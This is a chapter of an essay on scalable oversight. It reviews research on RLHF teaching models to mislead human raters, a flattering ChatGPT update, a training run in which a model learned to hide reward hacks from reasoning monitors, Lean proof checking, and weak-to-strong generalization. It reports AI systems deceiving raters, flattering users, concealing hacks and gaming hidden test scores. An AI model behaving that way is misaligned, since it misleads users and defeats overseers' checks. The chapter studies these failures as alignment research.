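In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead their raters. They used two tasks for which they could check correctness independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people had determined the right answer without a time limit. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as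 correct if it passed every test for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who could program in Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

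None of these raters supplied the reward during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments of the same kind and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward tracked the raters' verdicts better than true correctness did.

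After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct.

| Measure | Reading, reward from similar verdicts | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

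In one case, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They had started only a little better than chance, which is unsurprising because a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read.

Error rates rose for most raters (71% or 76% of the readers, depending on the reward, and 90% of the programmers). The rise did not come from a loss of effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

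The models learned different tactics for the two tasks. In the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model's were persuasive. When asked how open-access journals affect publishers' funds, the trained model made up quotations full of economic estimates, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

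In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, which the model had never seen. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but looked worse to the rater. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters checked for first, and it wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests.

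Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. A similar probe had detected faulty code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model that had learned through RLHF to mislead, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made persuasive.

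### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented these results as the product of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

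Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Training on approval then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had slipped from about 52% to 50%.

They also ran a version with the newer model and prompts but without restoring the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, and they report that reward hacking had already disappeared. They count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. This excludes runs where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found with human approval.

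According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real raters with little time can't check a long article either, and many developers shorten texts to save computing power. The team added that it had never prompted or rewarded the models to deceive people, so the models' success at misleading the human raters was still unintended.

The critics are right that the reading experiment doesn't show what a competent developer's RLHF would produce. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. They found that the programming experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an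 incentive to mislead.

The dispute narrows the finding but makes it more relevant in one way. Training on approval improved accuracy when the judge could check an answer against the text, as the objection to the five-step argument would predict. When the judge had no access to what made an answer right, training improved the model's arguments but not its answers. People would face this second condition with a superintelligence. However, Wen's reading model was bluffing, since it usually lacked the answer too, whereas the AI in the vault has the information and fails to report it.

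### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 a similar failure reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

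The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought it had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI had admitted in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than a controlled experiment would be.

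OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training, because both relied partly on users' approval. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company went ahead because the users had liked the update.

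People can recognise flattery, so this case did not involve a capability gap. Users approved of answers that were pleasant in the moment but bad for them later, so step 2 of the argument held, though for a different reason from the one the argument gives. The case fits the objection that present techniques are immature at least as well as it fits the argument. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and a suitable test would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI has since promised that behaviour problems can block a release even when the measurements look good.

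### The penalty on written reasoning

Google's case from October 2026 concerns a judge that reads a model's reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. Google discovered that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to this reasoning too. To estimate the effect, it analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

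Over the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, even though terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

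A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The shortcut still earned reward on the task, so hiding it earned more reward than giving it up, as it did for the agent that hid its error messages. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it mentioned them less in the original run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

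The run was small, and most hacks were still visible in the reasoning when the run ended. The result matters for the argument because written reasoning is one of the few ways to learn what a model is doing when its output is too hard to judge, and pressure to make that reasoning look good makes it less useful.

### How people found the errors

These results support steps 1 to 3. Training rewarded what the judge approved, approval departed from the truth when the judge lacked time, information or foresight, and more training could widen the gap. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and Google's run support step 3 most strongly, because the researchers could follow the change during training. The reading experiment supports it less strongly because of the missing text.

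Step 4, in which nobody can establish the truth, did not occur in any of these cases. A view with depth showed what the hand was really doing. Gao and colleagues could consult the gold model at any time, and Wen and colleagues had a full set of tests and readers with no time limit. OpenAI saw within days how its model treated real users, and Google could compare its model's solutions with its reasoning. OpenAI also needed only about 24 hours to withdraw the model, so that failure was not irreversible in the sense of step 5.

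In the reading experiment, the people who determined the correct answers differed from the misled raters mainly in having more time. Developers can allow more time for checking as long as the work remains within human understanding. But they have to suspect a problem before they choose a slower check, and Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who looks at a few outputs may be as easily convinced as the raters were.

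## Computer-checked proofs: judging work without understanding it

People can reliably check some work that they can't follow. In 2025, Kim and colleagues illustrated the limits of human oversight with the example of a mediocre mathematician supervising an AI that offers a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem. The mathematician has no correct proof to compare it with. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Within a day, people who had not followed the proof had established that it was correct. This counts against step 2 of the argument, in which approval diverges from ground truth once outputs exceed the judge's understanding.

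### How a proof checker works

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone gives the function a proof of something else, Lean rejects the step, much as it would reject a program that tried to multiply a number by a name. A long proof consists of an enormous number of such steps.

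Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how Lean checks a proof in two stages. The elaborator, a large part of Lean, translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into elementary steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks each step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. A sound kernel won't accept a false theorem because of a mistake by the AI or in the elaborator's translation of the proof. A person therefore has to trust the kernel and read the statement proved, but doesn't have to read the proof.

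This works because checking a proof takes far less effort than finding one. For a 20-step proof with 10 plausible moves at each step, a blind search could face 10²⁰ candidates, while the kernel would test 20 steps. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the hypothesis for about six weeks. One checker went through the finished proof in 28 minutes.

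Human referees do much worse with long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then had a machine check the proof, a project that took from 2003 to 2014.

AI agents now do that kind of translation on a large scale. The startup Axiom Math had its agents turn the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into computer-checked code. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the result is about 16 million lines long, for some 7,654 pages. The agents worked in parallel and found their own tasks. Because the theorems and definitions build on earlier ones, the agents had to keep every connection intact.

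### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional proof. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. The volunteers and developers behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, answered them in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full.

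| Buzzard's question | What the checkers did |
| --- | --- |
| Is the statement correct? | They used the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file that took the statement straight from Mathlib |
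| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | They ran several checkers, some by outside contributors in other programming languages, on the exported proof |

These questions also cover how an AI could cheat. If training rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, the model could learn to prove an easier statement under the same name, add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or exploit a bug. The last is a real possibility, since Lean's kernel has occasionally been wrong. But *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. The proof uses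 only Lean's three standard axioms, and Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks at MIT, put the chance that something is wrong at about zero.

Reading the statement still takes some expertise. In Mathlib's version, if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. A number theorist can confirm in an afternoon that this is harmless. The statement also predates the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to what Claude was able to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported on the project that produced the statement.

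### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Two weeks later, on 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was that there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere can be stretched and squeezed into an ordinary sphere without tearing or gluing, but not without creating creases or corners. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956.

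MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) outlines the argument of the 177-page main paper. The method builds an algebraic object out of the surfaces inside a four-dimensional space and counts its independent elements. A smooth change of shape can't alter that count. In the ordinary sphere, every surface misses at least one point, so it fits inside a ball, and all surfaces reduce to multiples of a single element. In the spaces the model constructed, families of doughnut-shaped surfaces yield infinitely many independent elements, so no smooth change can turn these spaces into the ordinary sphere.

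Few people can check the details of that argument. Paul Wedrich, a Hamburg mathematician who helped introduce the theory behind it, said specialists had only begun to study the details, according to UA.News' *OpenAI заявила про спростування гладкої гіпотези Пуанкаре*. But OpenAI also released a Lean proof, and its central theorem passed the checker in a separate public build, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

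The checked theorem establishes that the conjecture is false, which requires only one exotic sphere. The papers also conclude, among other things, that there are infinitely many. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* notes that the Lean proof doesn't cover these further results, and that OpenAI warned some results without a formal proof may have problems. In judging the further results, someone who can't follow 465 pages of topology is again in the same position as Kim's mathematician.

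The wording of the formal statement matters here too. If it had left out the requirement that the new space match the sphere by the looser standard, a four-dimensional doughnut would satisfy it, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of something trivial. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) begins with the question of whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions.

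### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Even when a computer-checked proof is valid and proves the right statement, the explanation published with it may not match it. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and published a 166-page paper along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true is therefore studying an argument that Lean did not check.

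There was no paper to compare for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as calling the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects someone could simplify it a great deal. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Mathematicians are now trying to extract a readable explanation.

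By contrast, ordinary expert judgement was still enough for the October 2026 result on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes must grow essentially with the square of the list's length, but an internal Anthropic model found a proof that it need not. Two computer scientists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, published the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* after simplifying and strengthening it, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

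Leading mathematicians discussed the future of their field at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. Many criticised AI companies for publishing large numbers of papers that people can hardly follow and for keeping details of new results secret, Hindustan Times reports. They said that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks an illusion of progress. But their criticism doesn't support step 2 for proofs that have passed Lean, because mathematicians have good reason to believe those results even if they don't understand them.

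### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) follow Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, and working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one.

People can judge answers to some fuzzy tasks reliably. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research includes many such tasks, and errors in it can go unnoticed. Debate between models is one proposed substitute for proof in these cases.

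Step 2 should therefore say that approval departs from ground truth once outputs exceed the judge's understanding, unless the judge has a way to check them that doesn't rely on understanding. Mathematics has such a check, and in 2026 it worked on some of the hardest problems anyone had posed. But it worked partly because people had already stated the problems precisely. Bernhard Riemann wrote down his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians had agreed on what it meant long before a computer proved anything. Someone who asks an AI for a sound economic policy or a safe successor model has no such statement to give it.

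Kim and colleagues also worried that the mathematician could not foresee the risks of the AI's proof. A checker doesn't help with that. If an AI found a fast way to break a widely used cipher, a formal proof would show that the method works, but not whether anyone should publish it.

### Whether safety could have a proof

Developers would like to check the claim "this model will not deceive us once deployed" in the same way. "This model" is easy to define formally, because a model is a list of numbers with exact rules for computing with them. "Once deployed" is harder, because it covers every conversation, document and tool the model will ever encounter, and nobody has a formal description of those. A claim about all possible inputs would not need one, but it would probably be false, since almost any model misbehaves on some strange input.

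"Deceive" is harder still to define formally. A rule against false statements would not be enough, because the agent that hid its error messages could truthfully report that the log contains no errors. If deceiving means causing a false belief on purpose, a formal definition has to specify what the user believes, what the model believes and what counts as the model's purpose. Friedl and colleagues have a formal definition of honesty, but it may not apply to a system that understands the world very differently from its developers.

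Developers can always check something narrower, such as whether a model answers each of 10,000 listed questions correctly. A computer can do this in minutes, but the result doesn't show how the model behaves in other situations. Researchers also cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and probes of a model's activations, and then take on the fuzzy task of judging what the results imply about the deployed system.

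Researchers who want provable guarantees reply that nobody has to formalize deception. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose proving claims about the effects of an AI's actions rather than its motives. Their scheme needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification under that model. The AI could then be far more capable than its users, and even hostile to them, because they would reject any plan without a valid proof. There are modest precedents in engineering, where chip designs are already proved to work, and in France, where researchers have used the same idea to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

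The specification for the imaginary vault, that the diamond stays in the room, would be easy to write, but the world model would have to cover the building, the machinery and everything a thief could do. If it left out the obscure effect in transistors that Christiano and colleagues imagined, the AI could supply a valid proof that the diamond is safe, and the thief could still take it. Lean can rule out mistakes in reasoning from a world model, but people must test by experiment whether the model fits the world. The AI may know more about that than they do.

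Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its margins of uncertainty are wide enough to contain the truth. They can add that people can inspect and test a description of a vault more easily than a neural network. These arguments are most convincing for systems with a narrow job, such as controlling a machine. For an assistant that advises people, the world model would have to include those people and what they come to believe, so its builders would need a formal account of deception after all.

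## The weak-to-strong experiment: GPT-2 supervising GPT-4

A proof checker helps only where people can state the task formally. For everything else, developers have to train on a human judge's labels, which are sometimes wrong. The system might copy the judge's mistakes, or it might learn from the labels which task people have in mind and then do it better than the judge could. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's superalignment team tried to find out which happens by using a small language model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

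The large model was GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the figures are out of date. Researchers still use the experiment's design and its accompanying measure.

### The design and the measure

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and a body of training text, but the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The "GPT-2" of the experiment was a member of this family at roughly GPT-2's level, not GPT-2 itself. None of the models had gone through RLHF. For each task, the team did three things:

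1. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its labels contained the mistakes of a weak model.
2. They trained the strong model, the "student", on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do the task. They called this result the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling that the student covers:

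PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, scores 1.

Burns and colleagues had a reason to hope for more than 0. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to indicate which of the student's existing representations to use, rather than teach it anything new. Christiano and colleagues had the same hope for the direct translator in the vault.

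### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

In nearly every pairing, the student outperformed its supervisor, though by very different amounts on the three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Most successful addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks | About 25% across the widest gap, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: nearly 80% across the widest gap |
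| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some narrow gaps | Intermediate models: higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations: 10 to 20 points higher |

The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The large improvement came from a confidence loss, an extra term in the quantity that training tries to reduce. Suppose the weak label is "no" but the student gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Ordinary training lowers that probability, while the extra term raises it by rewarding confidence in the answer the student already favors. A confident student can therefore keep its answer when the label is wrong. With this addition, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor did almost as well as GPT-3.5. The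 method made small students slightly worse, and it can only work where the student's own predictions are better than the labels.

In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best first move. Larger students recovered less of the gap under the same supervisor, as one would expect from the argument about capability gaps. The team then tried smaller steps, with two intermediate models before the final student. The weak model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for the next one up, and so on. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off with direct training.

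Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. The team took the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, replaced the human choices with a weak model's guesses, and tested whether a student trained on those guesses could predict the human choices. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 63%, against 60% for its supervisor. First training the student on the conversations without the preferences helped somewhat. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

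Even this covers only half of RLHF, because Burns and colleagues trained reward models but never trained another model against them. They left for future work the question of whether a student reward model would remain reliable in that second stage, where Gao and colleagues saw true quality rise and then fall.

The chess result supports the second form of the objection, in which developers build intermediate systems and never face a large capability gap. But in preliminary experiments, intermediate models helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. The team thinks intermediate models help when the difficulty comes from a wide gap. In reward modelling, the student recovered little even across narrow gaps, so dividing a wide gap into narrow ones did not help.

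### When a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

A student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and score a PGR of zero. The experiment's students trained on limited data for a short time, so they stayed well short of that, but they did move toward it. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 points higher on language tasks than training to the end. The team could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, which they call cheating because nobody supervising a superhuman system would have those answers.

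The student's copying also showed in how often it agreed with the supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 70%, they must share a mistake on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement exceeded the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly by making the student copy fewer mistakes.

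Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. The errors of smaller pretrained models seem to be hard for larger pretrained models to learn, at least from limited data. When the team varied the kind of error in the labels, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

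Theorists have since made this more precise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which the student surpasses its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and another in which the gain grows with the misfit between the two. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a student can beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warns that too much training on weak labels destroys the advantage. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers the opposite case, where the system can learn the judge's mistakes. So these results don't conflict with the worry about human simulators, but they suggest that a great deal depends on how easily the system can learn those mistakes.

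Another theoretical paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), analyses a strong model that learns a reward from a weaker one, and explains that it succeeds because the training elicits features the strong model already learned in pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar view through experiments with reinforcement learning, the step that Burns and colleagues left out. In its experiments, models were trained on reasoning problems with scarce data, with some wrong rewards, or with rewards derived from the models' own answers. Success depended largely on the state of the model before reinforcement learning began. Some models quickly reached their maximum reward by memorizing answers that their written reasoning did not support. Training them on explicit examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their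 ability to generalize, while more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help.

### Two ways in which the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues named two respects in which their setup differs from the real problem, and both could make the results too optimistic.

GPT-4 had no particular practice at predicting what a small model would say, whereas a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because people wrote much of its training text. It could therefore find human mistakes much easier to learn than GPT-4 found those of its weak supervisor. *Can a stronger model fake being a weaker one?* reports a recent test of whether newer models, when told to imitate an older one, more often picked the same wrong answers on questions the older model had got wrong. Mostly they did not. The newer models could imitate a level of ability but not the mistakes of a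 particular predecessor. This supports the suspicion that experiments between models leave out much of the danger.

The second difference is that the students' pretraining data probably included similar tasks. Simple science questions are all over the internet, often with good answers, so GPT-4's pretraining data included human-level performance on them. Nobody has written down superhuman answers for a superhuman system to train on. It would have to acquire that knowledge in some other way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might not bring it out as easily. Burns and colleagues ran one small test of this with images, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

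*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the superhuman case because it includes a task at which language models are already far better than people. Five human annotators got 60% of the test questions right. A model fine-tuned on labels it generated itself, with no human labels, got 80%, as high as when it was trained on the correct answers. But the paper also constructs a case where this method has to fail. Someone who loves the sun prefers any poem that contains the word "sun", but the model is told only to pick the better poem. It did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

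The method therefore depends on the wanted concept being salient, or prominent among the things the model represents. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are too easy, because nothing in them stands out more than the truth, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tried a range of methods, including ones that train on easy questions in the hope of good answers to hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. A model trained on human text might well represent "what a person would believe" more prominently than "what is true", and the labels could then elicit the first concept instead of the second.

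### Replications and a change of data

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, replicated the basic effect. It found a positive PGR on all but four of the datasets it tried, and on those four the weak model was already nearly perfect.

Weak-to-strong generalization is less robust when the data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and repeated the experiment with two Qwen models. In one case, a student given only plain training on weak labels beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on comparisons like those in training, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

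In another case, a student trained with the confidence loss reached a PGR of 1,537.5% on familiar data, while its transfer to a different set was slightly negative. Such a high PGR shows a weakness of the measure, which is meaningful only when the ceiling is well above the weak supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling is 80.1% and the student scores 81.5%, the PGR is 1,500%, although the student has gained only 1.5 percentage points.

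Le and colleagues reduced the problem with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. When they trained the student on one helpfulness dataset and tested it on another, the penalty raised its lead over its supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But even with the penalty, one student ended up 2.61 points behind its supervisor on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead has the student learn from several supervisors at once and adjust how much weight each one gets, because weak supervisors vary more in quality when the data change. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was.

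These shifts are small compared with the one that matters for superalignment, from answers people can judge to answers they can't. The datasets differ in prompts, style and labellers, but people can judge the answers in all of them.

### AI agents that tried to raise the score

In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on improving the measure. Each copy could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings with the others. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, so it resembled the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023.

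Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, nearly closing the gap, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is not quite even, since the people tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows what the better ideas had in common. It treats the weak label as the word of an unreliable witness and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model puts the chance of "yes" at 80%, and the supervisor, who is right 70% of the time, says "no". By Bayes' rule the chance of "yes" is then

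(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the method trains the student towards "yes", against the label. If the strong model had started at 55%, the result would be 34% and the label would prevail. The actual method also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example, and repeats the calculation as the student improves.

The researchers then tried the agents' ideas in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives these results for two of the best methods:

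| Setting | Best method | Second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot preferences, where the agents developed the methods | 0.97 | Not stated |
| Checking mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Checking code | 0.47 | Worse than no method |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system | No significant gain from the one method tried | |

The result for code is still about double what the human researchers achieved. On Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one based on Bayes' rule. They think it failed because the strong model's opinions on real production data were too weak to correct many labels, much like the 55% in the example. They suspect a better way of asking the model for its opinion would have helped. Anthropic's more general explanation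 is that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

Some of the shortcuts the agents exploited had nothing to do with the task. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which made the supervisor unnecessary. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the set and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries that used them, but new tricks appeared after each repair, and limits on the number of submissions helped only when they were very strict.

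### What a test with known answers can show

All of these experiments depend on ground truth, including the ones that hide it from the student. Researchers need it to compute the PGR, to choose between methods and to catch the agents' tricks. They would have neither a ceiling model nor a score for a superhuman system doing a task that nobody can judge.

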